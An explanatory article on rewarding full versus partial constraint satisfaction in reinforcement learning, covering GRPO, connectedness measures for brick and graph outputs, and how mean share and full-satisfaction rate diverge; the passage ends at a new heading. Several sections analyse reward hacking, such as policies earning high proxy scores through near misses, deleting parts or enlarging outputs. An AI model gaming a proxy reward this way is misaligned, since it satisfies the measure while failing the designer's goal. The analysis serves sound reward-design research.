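# Partial-credit rewards for constraints: how scoring the share satisfied changes what a policy learns

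## Pass-fail and graded rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring each of its attempts with a number (the reward) and making higher-scoring attempts more likely. Often the designer wants the model to meet a constraint, such as "all parts of this object are connected". The reward can be 1 when the constraint holds and 0 when it does not, or it can be proportional to how much of the object satisfies the constraint.

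Suppose a small table made of toy bricks fills 200 voxels, the unit cubes of a grid. One connected piece standing on the ground fills 192 of them, and a single two-by-four brick floating next to the tabletop fills the other 8. Because the table is not fully connected, its pass-fail reward is 0, the same as for 200 scattered cubes. Its graded reward is 192/200, or 0.96. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, trained a language model to write brick models as lists of bricks, using a graded score equal to 1 minus the fraction of occupied voxels not connected to the main grounded piece.

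So the same table either fails outright or gets a nearly perfect score, depending on one line in the reward function. That line affects what the model ends up producing, though not always in the way the designer intended.

### Items, shares and the two rewards

A *constraint* is a condition that an output has to meet in full. To pay for part of it, the designer first has to cut it into *items*, units that a checker can mark right or wrong one at a time. In the table an item is a voxel, and a voxel passes if it belongs to the main grounded piece. For a computer program an item might be one unit test, a small automatic check that the program gives the right answer on one input. Write m for the number of items, and let sₖ be 1 if the output satisfies item k and 0 if it does not. Then:

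- share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m
- pass-fail reward = 1 if the share equals 1, otherwise 0
- graded reward = the share

Any reward that rises with the share counts as graded, but the plain share is the simplest case. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) write the pass-fail reward as a product, s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ, and the graded one as a mean. These definitions are equivalent to the earlier ones, but the product makes it easy to see that a single zero makes the whole reward zero, whether all of the other 199 items passed or none did. Names vary between papers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "binary" and "pass-rate" rewards, and the graded kind is also commonly called "partial credit".

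The share of m items satisfied can take at most m + 1 values. The table allows about two hundred values. A prompt with two instructions allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, so a graded reward adds just one step between failure and success.

A *near miss* is an output, like the table, that has a high share but still fails the constraint. A model's *full-satisfaction rate* is the fraction of its outputs in which every item passes.

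Only some items are worth satisfying individually. If a user gives five instructions and the model follows four, the user may well have got something useful. But nobody wants voxel 117 to be attached for its own sake. The share of attached voxels measures how far a property extends over an object, and there are usually several ways to measure that. A designer could also have counted *components* and would have got a different number for the same table. A component is a maximal set of parts that all link to one another, directly or through other parts. The table has two, and a connected object has exactly one.

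Both kinds of reward are used wherever a program can check the result. Besides brick structures, programs can check game levels, an area that *PCGRL* (2020) opened to reinforcement learning by treating level design as a game. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) measures a level's playability as the share of its gold pieces that can be reached. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lara, Milios and colleagues, 2026) scores how well the links between rooms match those the client requested. For code, the checks are unit tests. In instruction following, both rewards are used on much the same checks. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) rewards the fraction of instructions that the response satisfies, while *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open language models, scores each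 requirement separately but gives a reward only if all of them are met.

### How a reward changes a policy

The model in training is a *policy*, which here means a probability distribution over outputs. A brick model asked for a table a hundred times will write a hundred somewhat different tables, some connected and some not. Training changes how likely each kind of table is on later requests, without repairing any particular table.

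What training tries to increase is the *expected reward*, the average reward over the prompts and over everything the policy might output, with each output weighted by its probability:

J = average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y)

The sum runs over all outputs y, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives output y for prompt x, and R is the reward. J is the full-satisfaction rate when R is the pass-fail reward, and the average share of constraints satisfied when R is that share.

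Nobody can add up every possible table, so policy-gradient methods work from samples. They draw some outputs, score them, and compare each score with a baseline, some estimate of what the policy typically earns on that prompt. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the *advantage*, A. Each output then contributes a small change to the model's parameters:

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes output y more probable. The advantage multiplies this direction, so the sign of the advantage determines whether the step makes y more or less probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule for single actions, which is to raise the probability of an action with positive advantage, lower it for a negative one, and make only a small update when the advantage is close to zero.

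The rewards here are never negative, so without a baseline, each update would push up the probability of a table with a share of 0.3 whenever it was sampled, though less strongly than for the 0.96 table. The updates are still correct on average, because probabilities must sum to one and the stronger pushes outweigh the weaker ones. The same textbook gives the general result that a baseline that does not depend on the action changes the variance of the gradient but not its expected value. With only a handful of samples per prompt, that variance is a large part of the problem.

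How training changes an output's probability depends on more than its advantage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out the dynamics for a simplified policy. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, an output's *logit* (the raw score that the policy converts into a probability) grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. A common output with a modest advantage can therefore gain faster than a rare output with a large one. When outputs share features, as in any real language model, raising one output's logit also changes the logits of similar outputs.

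### The GRPO advantage

Most of the experiments that compare the two rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older method, PPO, gets its baseline by training a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, a *rollout group*, and lets them serve as each other's baseline. If the group has rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of output i is:

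Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

The formula subtracts the group's average reward from the output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. In practice, people add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Group sizes vary a lot. Lara and colleagues sample 4 floor plans per request, Li and colleagues sample 16 programs per problem, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

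Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, points out an advantage of this baseline over a learned one. All the outputs in a group answer the same prompt, so comparing them cancels out the prompt's difficulty.

Two details of the formula matter for graded rewards. The first is that, in the basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. The update therefore makes the tokens for the 192 well-placed voxels and the one hovering brick all more likely or all less likely, because a score of 0.96 shows how much went wrong but not where. The policy can learn where the error is only statistically, over many samples, some with the misplaced brick and some without it.

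The other detail is the division by σ, which removes the scale of the rewards, so a group whose shares differ by one percentage point can produce advantages as large as those from a group whose shares differ by fifty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions with little variation in their answers. It also mentions a proposal to leave the division out. However, questions that the model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right would then count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

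### Why people pay for partial success

Suppose that no output in a group passes. Every pass-fail reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from that prompt, however close some of the outputs came. (A group in which everything passes also gives no signal, but there the model has less left to learn.)

Groups whose outputs all pass or all fail are common when the pass rate is low. If each output passes independently with probability p, all G outputs in a group get the same result with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. With a 5 percent chance of passing and groups of 8, about 66 percent of groups contain no pass. With a 1 percent chance and groups of 16, the figure is about 85 percent.

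Unanimous groups tend to be more common in real training data than the formula predicts from the average success rate. Nie and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where their model's average success rate was 32.5 percent. That average predicts that 56 percent of groups of two will be unanimous, but they found 90 percent. In the sampled attempts, the model had never solved 57.5 percent of the problems and had always solved another 22.5 percent, so two attempts could disagree on only the remaining fifth. In a separate run with groups of four, 54.75 percent of the 800 logged groups were all-fail and 14.5 percent were all-pass. That is a single run, and the exact figures will differ for other models and tasks, but variation in success rates between problems always makes unanimous groups more common than the average predicts.

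Verma reports an extreme case in which a pass-fail reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps because the model could not do the task even occasionally.

A graded reward restores some of the training signal that a pass-fail reward loses. Four broken tables that satisfy between 30% and 96% of their constraints all get the same pass-fail reward, so GRPO has nothing to compare. Under the graded reward, tables that score above the group's mean become more likely and those below it less likely. The hope is that the policy will progress from bad tables to near misses, and then to tables that satisfy every constraint. That last step is an assumption, and much of the argument for graded rewards depends on it.

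A graded reward still gives zero advantage when every output in a group satisfies the same share of items, and such ties are common with only two or three items. On a task far beyond the model, every attempt can fail every item, and the graded reward then provides no more signal than a pass-fail one. For the 156-step run, Verma addressed this by using an easier task and gradually increasing the difficulty. Another option is to keep the reward unchanged and sample larger groups, or resample until the outputs receive different rewards.

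Zhang and colleagues raise a different concern, which they call reward ambiguity. Two responses can each satisfy three of five instructions but fail different ones, and they get the same reward regardless of which ones they failed. When the rewards do differ, the higher-scoring response may still have broken an instruction that the lower-scoring one followed. Training then favours the whole response, including its failure on that instruction.

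### Proxies and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a designer rewards in place of the property they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that designers usually use one because the true objective is expensive, noisy or hard to observe. The share of attached voxels is a slightly strange proxy, because connectedness itself is easy to check. The designer rewards the share because connected tables are too rare at the start for the policy to learn from them.

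*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what the designer wanted it to measure. A policy that produced only tables that score 0.96 would earn almost the maximum graded reward, even though none of its tables would be connected. Pass-fail rewards can be hacked too. Shang and colleagues note that unit tests are always incomplete, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

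## Choosing what to measure: the example of connectedness

A structure is either connected or not, but several numbers can serve as a proxy for connectedness, including the share of attached voxels. These proxies rank disconnected structures differently.

Suppose structures A and B have 100 parts each. A has a main piece of 97 parts and 3 parts that touch nothing. B has two separate pieces of 50. Both fail the pass-fail test. By the share of parts in the largest piece, A scores 0.97 and B scores 0.50. But A has four pieces and B has two, so a designer who counts pieces will rank B above A.

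### How a program finds the components

Flood fill is the simplest method. The program labels any part 1, then gives the same label to every part that touches it, then to every part that touches those, until it finds no new parts. If any part is still unlabeled, the program starts again there with the label 2, and so on until every part has a label. The number of labels used is the number of components.

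Union-find works from a list of links. Every part begins in its own group, and the program goes through the links one at a time, merging the two groups that each link joins. Both methods give the same answer, and both are fast, with running time roughly proportional to the number of parts and links. Union-find is useful when parts arrive one by one, because the program can update the groups without starting over.

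The designer has to decide what counts as a link, and this choice matters more than the algorithm. On a grid, two cubes might count as neighbours only if they share a face, or also if they meet at an edge or a corner. Toy bricks add a complication, because bricks lying side by side on one layer share faces but do not hold each other. Ten columns of bricks pressed side by side therefore form one component in a graph of occupied voxels, but ten in a graph of which bricks support which. Xu and colleagues mention both graphs, which would give such a wall very different scores.

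### Six measures, applied to A and B

Let n be the number of parts, k the number of components, and c₁, c₂, … cₖ the component sizes, with c₁ the largest.

- **Number of components:** k, which is 1 for a connected structure.
- **Share of parts outside the main component:** 1 − c₁/n. The reward is then c₁/n, the share inside it.
- **Detached share of components:** (k − 1)/k, if every component except the main one counts as detached.
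- **Share of linked pairs:** the probability that two different parts, picked at random, lie in the same component. This is the sum of cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) over all components, divided by n(n − 1).
- **Joining distance:** the total length of the shortest set of bridges that would make the structure one piece.
- **Edit distance to a required graph:** the smallest number of additions and removals, of parts or of links, that turns the output into a graph the designer has specified.

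The first four measures depend only on the sizes of the pieces. For linked pairs, A has 97 × 96 = 9,312 out of a possible 100 × 99 = 9,900, or 0.94, and B has 2 × 50 × 49 = 4,900, or 0.49. The two distances require more information. Suppose that each stray in A lies 2 units from the main piece, that the halves of B lie 5 units apart, and that each structure matches its required graph except for the missing links that would join its pieces, three in A and one in B.

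| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts in the main component | 0.97 | 0.50 | A |
| Number of components | 4 | 2 | B |
| Detached share of components | 3/4 | 1/2 | B |
| Share of linked pairs | 0.94 | 0.49 | A |
| Joining distance | 6 | 5 | B |
| Edit distance | 3 | 1 | B |

If the halves of B were 10 units apart, A would win on joining distance, and nothing else in the table would change.

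The detached share of components, (k − 1)/k, adds no information to the component count k, because it depends only on k. The share only spaces the counts differently. Going from two components to one lowers it by 0.5, while going from eleven to ten lowers it by less than 0.01, so a policy that produces badly scattered structures gets almost no extra reward for making them slightly less scattered.

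When a structure has one large piece and a few small fragments, the share of linked pairs is roughly the square of the main-component share (0.97² is 0.94). This approximation fails when the leftover parts form sizeable pieces of their own, because the main-component share ignores how the leftovers are arranged. A structure with a main piece of 60 parts and 40 single parts scores higher than B on main-component share (0.60 to 0.50) but lower on linked pairs (0.36 to 0.49).

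### How far the measures can disagree

Network researchers have studied these disagreements while working out which nodes to remove to break a network up as thoroughly as possible, or which to protect to prevent that. They need a measure of how broken up the network is. *Learning to Detect Critical Nodes in Sparse Graphs via Feature Importance Awareness* (2021) uses the number of linked pairs left after the removals, a formulation it credits to Arulselvan and colleagues in 2009. The survey *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks* (2025) lists minimising linked pairs and minimising the largest component as separate problems. In *Learning to Compress Graphs via Dual Agents for Consistent Topological Robustness Evaluation* (2025), Chai, Wang and colleagues chose linked pairs because many real systems work only as long as their nodes can reach one another.

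Uğurlu (2026), in *Objective Transfer in Single-Node Network Criticality*, examined how well optimising one of these numbers serves another when a single node is removed from a connected network. In any such network, removing the node that destroys the most linked pairs does at least 2 − √2, or about 59 percent, of the greatest possible damage to the largest component. Removing the node that most damages the largest component does at least two-thirds of the greatest possible damage to linked pairs. There is no such guarantee if component count is either the number optimised or the number that matters, and the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

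One of Uğurlu's constructions is a long chain of nodes that ends in a hub, with several single nodes attached to the hub. With a chain of 100 and 10 attached nodes, removing the hub leaves eleven components, far more than any other removal, but the largest component shrinks only from 111 nodes to 100. Removing a node near the middle of the chain leaves just two components, but the larger has only 55 nodes. This is the same contrast as between A and B, small fragments versus halves.

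Even the two related measures can rank the same two removals differently. In one nine-node network, a centre is joined to two hubs, and each hub has three leaves. Removing the centre leaves two pieces of four nodes, with 12 linked pairs. Removing a hub instead leaves a piece of five nodes and three single nodes, so the main piece is larger but there are only 10 linked pairs.

These are worst cases, and they are rare in small networks. Uğurlu enumerated every connected network of up to ten nodes. Of the 261,080 with nine nodes, only 129 had no node that was the best choice for both linked pairs and largest component. Of the 853 with seven nodes, only 8 had no node that was best for both largest component and component count. The theorem is also about removing nodes, so it doesn't directly apply to training a policy to build things. Still, it suggests that rewarding linked pairs is a moderate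 error when the designer cares about the largest component, and that rewarding a low component count may hardly help with either.

### Joining, deleting and enlarging

Suppose a policy produces structures like A and training pushes its score up. The policy might learn to join the strays to the main piece, which is presumably what the designer wanted. It might instead learn to leave the strays out, or to build a bigger main piece so that the same strays make up a smaller share of the structure. With 3 strays in a structure of 300 parts, the main-component share is 0.99.

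| Measure | A as it stands | Strays joined | Strays deleted | Main piece enlarged to 297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts in the main component | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Number of components | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Detached share of components | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Share of linked pairs | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Joining distance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Edit distance | 3 | 0 | 6 | at least 403 |

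The table assumes that the main piece grows away from the strays, since otherwise it might reach them. The edit distances assume that each stray needs one link and that each added part brings at least one link.

Enlarging the output improves the score only under the two measures that divide by its size. This is easy to overlook because the score rises while the number of strays stays the same. The detached share of components has a similar problem if "detached" means "not touching the ground", because then several components can count as attached. One grounded piece and three floating ones give a share of 3/4. Scattering six loose bricks on the ground lowers it to 3/10.

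Deleting is harder to rule out, because the structure that remains really is connected, and the pass-fail reward also gives it full credit. Deleting may even be the right repair for three crumbs. For B, it removes half the object, and a policy that took deletion to the extreme would leave a single brick, which is also connected. Something else in the reward has to penalize missing parts, as the term for matching a target shape does in the brick-building system.

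Changing the denominator also helps. If the task calls for 100 parts, the designer can divide by 100 however many parts the policy produces, and deleting the strays then leaves the score at 97/100. But the policy could add three parts to the main piece and reach 100/100 with the strays still floating, so the numerator should count only parts that fill required positions. Chai and colleagues also use a denominator that the policy cannot change. They train one agent to find the nodes that hold a network together, and its return is the number of linked pairs that its removals destroy, divided by the number in the original network.

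Ecologists ran into the same difficulties in scoring how well habitat patches connect. In *Representing connectivity*, Neel, Tumas and Marsden (2014) compared reserve plans for three rare plants in California and warned that many connectivity measures rise as habitat breaks into more patches, or fail to separate the loss of area from the isolation of what remains. One of the two measures they describe as free of these faults is the probability that two individuals placed at random in the landscape fall in the same component. It resembles the share of linked pairs, except that it divides by the square of the whole landscape's area, including empty ground. An individual placed on empty ground can reach nobody, so removing a patch never raises the score.

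If structure A's parts are treated as habitat in a landscape of 400 cells, the score is (97² + 3)/400², or 0.059. Deleting the strays lowers it very slightly, and joining them to the main piece raises it to 0.063. Enlarging the main piece to 297 parts raises it to 0.55. This suits conservation, where more connected habitat is better. For a table that is supposed to have 100 parts, the same formula would reward adding parts far more than attaching the strays.

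Of the six measures, only edit distance rewards joining and no other move, but it needs a required graph. Floor plans have one, because the client lists which rooms should connect. When the rooms have names, the program simply counts missing and surplus links. Without names, it must first find the best matching between the two sets of nodes, which becomes very slow for large graphs. The count treats all links alike, though, so a missing door that cuts a flat in two gets the same penalty as a missing door between rooms that remain reachable another way.

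*Graph-GRPO* (2026) trains a model that generates graphs, including molecules whose reward depends partly on how well they bind to a protein. For that task, the scoring program deletes all but the largest connected component of each graph before scoring it. Stray atoms don't lower the reward, so training gives the policy no direct incentive to attach them or stop producing them. This is harmless if the people using the molecules also discard stray atoms. If they don't, the reward can be high even though few of the raw outputs are connected.

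### Measuring the gap in structural design

The most careful use of distance comes from topology optimisation, the computer search for the best way to distribute material within a fixed region. *Investigating the Interplay of Parameterization and Optimizer in Gradient-Free Topology Optimization* (Westra, Olarte Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test case, a beam inside a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. The left edge is fixed and a load acts at the middle of the right edge. The goal is to minimise *compliance*, a measure of how far the beam bends under the load, while filling at most half of the rectangle with material.

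Simulating a beam that is in pieces can produce unstable or meaningless numbers. Westra and colleagues therefore check connectedness from the geometry alone, before any simulation:

1. Find the components, and for every pair measure the shortest straight-line distance between them.
2. Find the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of bridges with the smallest total length that links all the components.
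3. Add up the lengths of those bridges.
4. Add the distance from the load point to the nearest component, and the distance from the support to the nearest component.

The total is zero only for a single piece that reaches both the support and the load. The last step matters because a solid block floating in the middle of the rectangle is a single connected piece but can't hold up the load. It also limits deletion, since removing a useless fragment carries no penalty but removing the piece that meets the load opens a gap there.

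To turn the distance into a score, Westra and colleagues rescale the rectangle to a unit square and divide the total by √2, the length of the square's diagonal. For a design that breaks a constraint, the score (lower is better) is about 500 plus 1,000 times the sum of this scaled gap and any excess material. They chose 500 as an estimate of the worst compliance a valid design could have, after trying single horizontal beams of different thicknesses. With no excess material, a scaled gap of 0.10 therefore scores about 600 and a gap of 0.05 about 550. A design with no gap and no excess material is scored by its actual compliance, which should be below 500. The score therefore improves as an invalid design gets closer to meeting the constraints, and no invalid design outranks a valid one as long as the estimate holds.

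The slope may well matter in practice. In one version of the problem with ten variables, only about one in 20,000 possible designs was valid. Yet one of the optimisers, which fits a statistical model to its past attempts, made only about 50 invalid attempts on average before finding valid designs built from beams. Westra and colleagues did not run the same search with a flat penalty for every broken design, so it is unclear how much of this speed came from measuring the gap.

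Olarte Rodríguez, Serhat and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization is Not Enough*, used a similar constraint for beams made of fibre composites. They sum the gaps to the load, to the support and within the structure, multiply the total by 200, and run the simulation only when no gap remains. They note that the score can jump when the last gap closes, which is hard to model for optimisers that fit a smooth surface to the scores.

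The paper's formula omits the 500-point offset, which leaves a small loophole. A gap of 0.0003 gives a penalty of 200 × 0.0003 = 0.06. The median run of HEBO, one of the stronger optimisers tested, ended with a compliance of about 0.07 when it optimised shape and fibres in turn. Under the formula alone, a beam split by a hairline crack could score better than a connected one. The range of gaps where this happens is so narrow that it may never have affected a result, but the same omission in a reward with coarser units would reward a policy for stopping just short of connecting.

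### Which measure tracks the effort of repair

The amount of work needed to repair a broken structure seems like a natural basis for its score. That amount depends on which of several operations counts as a repair.

If one link can join any two pieces at any distance, then k components need k − 1 links. A needs three and B needs one, so the component count tracks the effort exactly. A network of computers is roughly like this, if cable is cheap. If joining takes material, the effort grows with the length of the bridges, and joining distance is the better guide. If the repair consists of discarding whatever is loose, the effort depends on the number of parts thrown away, 3 for A and 50 for B, which the share outside the main component measures. How A and B should be ranked therefore depends on which repair the designer has in mind.

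A useful measure should also respond to partial progress. Suppose every output in a rollout group looks like B, with two halves of 50, but the gap ranges from 5 units down to 1. The main-component share (0.50), the component count (2) and the linked pairs are the same for all of them, so a reward based on any of these gives every output zero advantage under GRPO, just as a pass-fail reward would. Only the joining distance distinguishes the outputs whose halves nearly touch from the others.

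Some measures even penalise progress. Placing a brick 1 unit wide in the middle of B's 5-unit gap, as the start of a bridge, raises the number of components from two to three. It also lowers the main-component share from 0.500 to 0.495 and the share of linked pairs from 0.495 to 0.485. Only the joining distance improves, from 5 to 4, because two gaps of 2 units remain. A policy trained on any of the other three measures would, if anything, learn to avoid building partial bridges.

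Joining distance also has weaknesses. The straight line between two pieces may pass through space where the designer allows no material. The distance also does not depend on size, so a tiny piece 10 units away adds the same penalty as half the object at that distance, and the policy can easily remove the penalty by leaving the tiny piece out.

A deeper problem arises when a policy writes its structures as text, because structures with very different shapes may differ by only a few tokens. If the policy writes each brick's position relative to the one before, a single wrong offset could displace half the object and produce B, while A might contain three unrelated mistakes. None of the geometric measures would reflect this difference in the number of mistakes. To get a rough idea of which measure comes closest, a designer can take a sample of failed outputs, search for the fewest token changes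 that would make each one pass, and see which measure ranks the failures in nearly the same order.

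## What each reward asks the policy to maximise

An output that satisfies a larger share of the constraints never gets a lower pass-fail reward. But training raises the average reward over all the policy's outputs, and the average share and the average pass-fail reward can rank policies in opposite orders.

### Separate and joint probabilities

Let pₖ be the probability that an output satisfies item k. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the items depend on one another, so:

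- expected share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m
- expected pass-fail reward = the probability that items 1, 2, … and m all hold in the same output

The expected share of constraints satisfied depends only on the probability of satisfying each one. The expected pass-fail reward is the joint probability of satisfying them all, which those separate probabilities don't determine.

Suppose a user asks for an answer that is in French and under fifty words, and a policy follows each instruction half the time. At least three different policies fit that description:

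| Policy | Both | French only | Short only | Neither | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both or neither | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Follows each independently | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Follows exactly one | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

The first policy gives the user what they asked for half the time and the third never does, but a reward of 0.5 per instruction scores them equally. Shang and colleagues compared this reward with one given only when both constraints are met, and they treated full correctness as the true goal.

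The same improvement also raises the two rewards by different amounts. Suppose the items are independent and the policy satisfies one 90 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Under the share, one more percentage point on either item adds 0.005. Under the pass-fail reward, a point on the weak item adds 0.009 and a point on the strong item only 0.002, because an improvement counts only in outputs where the other item is also satisfied. The pass-fail reward therefore favours improving the weakest item, while the share favours improving whichever item is easiest to improve.

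### How much a high share guarantees

Let s be the policy's mean share and F its full-satisfaction rate. Two short arguments limit how far apart they can be.

An output that passes has a share of 1, and one that fails has a share of at least 0. The mean share s is therefore at least F, the fraction of outputs that pass.

In the other direction, the average output has m(1 − s) failed items. Every output that fails has at least one of them, so the fraction of outputs that fail is at most m(1 − s). Together:

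max(0, 1 − m(1 − s)) ≤ F ≤ s

With a mean share of 0.97, the upper limit is always 0.97, but the lower limit depends heavily on the number of items:

| Items | Mean failed items per output | Lowest possible F | F if items are independent and equally likely | Highest possible F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

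The full-satisfaction rate F is lowest for a given mean share when the failures are spread out, one per output where possible, and highest when they are concentrated in a few outputs that fail everything. With three instructions, a mean share of 0.97 guarantees that F is at least 90 percent, whatever the pattern of failures. With a hundred voxels, F could be zero at the same mean share, and a mean share of at least 0.999 would be needed to guarantee an F of 90 percent.

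Knowing the separate probabilities can lower the upper limit on F, because the items can't all hold more often than the least likely one does. Three items with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.93 have a mean of 0.97, but F can't exceed 0.93.

Voxels come loose a whole brick at a time, so brick size limits how many tables can fail the connectedness constraint at a given mean share. With 200 voxels per table and a mean share of 0.97, the average table has 6 detached voxels. If the policy uses only two-by-four bricks, every failed table has at least 8, so at most 6/8 of tables can fail. If it can also use single-voxel bricks, every table could have 6 detached voxels and fail.

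The same inequalities appear in *multi-label classification*, where a program chooses which of several labels apply to an item, such as the topics of a news story. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, state that the all-or-nothing error is at least the per-label error and at most the number of labels times the per-label error. They wanted to explain why, with few labels, classifiers trained on the per-label error often did as well on the all-or-nothing measure as classifiers trained on it directly, or better, even though earlier theory held that the two measures conflict. That theory had assumed that the classifier could take any form and that the true probabilities were known. Without those assumptions, Wu and Zhu proved limits on the all-or-nothing error that grow in proportion to the number of labels when training uses the per-label error, but only with its square root when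 training uses the all-or-nothing error. Their experimental results were consistent with these limits. The work concerns classifiers that learn from correct answers, so it only suggests what might happen in reinforcement learning, but it fits the table above, where the choice between the rewards matters less with three items than with a hundred.

When both averages are available, they also show how bad the failures are. If f is the mean share among failed outputs, then s = F + (1 − F)f, which rearranges to:

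f = (s − F) / (1 − F)

If the mean share is 0.97 and the full-satisfaction rate is 0.94, then 6% of responses miss at least one constraint, and those responses score 0.5 on average. If the mean share is the same but the full-satisfaction rate is 0.70, then 30% of responses miss at least one constraint, and they score 0.9 on average.

### When the worse policy scores higher

Suppose policy P1 always produces structures with a share of 0.97, so none of them is connected. Policy P2 produces a connected structure 60 percent of the time and otherwise one with a share of 0.3. Its mean share is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. P1 scores higher under the graded reward (0.97 against 0.72), but P2 scores higher under the pass-fail reward (0.6 against 0).

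The gap can be much larger. A policy that connects 95 percent of its structures and gets the same low share on the rest has a mean share of 0.965, which is still below P1's. The reversal can also happen without randomness. One policy could produce a near miss for each of ten requests, while another solves six completely and fails badly on four.

Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, report averages with the same kind of reversal. They trained BrickGPT, a language model that writes brick structures from text descriptions, and scored each brick for stability with a physics solver. The solver looks for a set of forces that keeps every brick still. A brick gets 0 if no such balance exists or if holding it would take more friction than its studs can supply, and otherwise the fraction of the friction capacity left unused. A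 structure is stable only if every brick scores above 0. For comparison, they converted the output of several 3D-shape generators into bricks:

| Method | Mean brick stability | Stable structures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Mesh | 0.894 | 50.8% |
| LGM | 0.942 | 25.2% |
| BrickGPT without rollback | 0.947 | 24.0% |
| XCube | 0.964 | 75.2% |
| BrickGPT | 0.996 | 98.8% |

LLaMA-Mesh has the lowest mean brick score in the table but twice as many stable structures as LGM. The mean excludes the roughly 5 percent of LLaMA-Mesh's outputs that are invalid, but they count as failures in the last column, so they can't explain why it has more stable structures. The brick score isn't exactly the share of bricks that hold, since a brick that holds can still score below 1. But the ranking reverses mainly for the same reason it could with a share, which is that a structure with 150 bricks falls down if one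 is unstable, even though its mean is high.

BrickGPT's *rollback* removes everything from the first unstable brick onward and has the model continue from there. It raised the mean by only 0.049 but increased the proportion of stable structures from about a quarter to nearly all.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied such reversals in general in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. In their introductory example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans, though it can score them equally when the owner prefers one. A reward that counts only the attic can reverse the ranking, because it places cleaning the attic alone above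 cleaning the other two rooms.

That holds when the robot follows one fixed plan. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies can also act at random, two rewards avoid every reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The share and the pass-fail reward don't rank all policies identically, since two failed outputs can have different shares but both get a pass-fail reward of 0. So pairs like P1 and P2 must exist for any constraint that an output can fail to different degrees. The theorem also applies when only policies that already score nearly the maximum are considered, so such pairs exist among them too.

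A reversal somewhere among all possible policies doesn't mean that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, because almost every useful proxy fails it, and argues that reward hacking should require the true reward to fall below some threshold. For a constraint, one reasonable threshold is the full-satisfaction rate before training. By that standard, graded training that raises the rate from 5 percent to 50 percent hasn't been hacked, even if another reward would have raised it to 80 percent.

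#### Asking the designer instead

Whether P1 is worse than P2 depends on what the structures are for. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to check this by comparing the reward's rankings with those of the people it is meant to serve. Its first test compared a car that crashes halfway through its journey with one that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which the totals could be calculated, seven gave the crash a higher total.

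The second test compares a bad, a middling and a good outcome. It finds the probability p at which, under the reward function, the middling outcome for certain is worth the same as a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. For driving, the outcomes were crashing, staying parked and arriving. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of them came from a racing game, where safety matters less.

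The same test works for a near miss. Suppose the bad outcome is a structure with a share of 0.3, the middling one has a share of 0.97, and the good one is fully connected. Under the share reward, the certain middling outcome and a gamble with probability p of the good one are equal when 0.97 = p + 0.3(1 − p), which gives p of about 0.957. A designer who uses this reward therefore refuses any gamble with less than a 95.7 percent chance of a connected structure. Under the pass-fail reward, p is 0, so any chance above zero is worth taking.

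Most designers would probably put p in between. If a designer would take the gamble at 20 percent and considers the bad structure worthless, a near miss should be worth 0.2 to them, far from both 0.97 and 0.

Grading each constraint on a scale can also rank a response that meets fewer constraints above one that meets more. Suppose one response narrowly breaks three length limits and scores 0.9 on each, while another meets two exactly and scores 0.5 on the third. The means are 0.90 and 0.83, so the response that meets none of the limits scores higher. *ScopeIF* (2026), which presents a method for training models to follow precise instructions, warns about this effect and adds extra reward for each constraint that a response meets in full.

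### When both rewards have the same best policy

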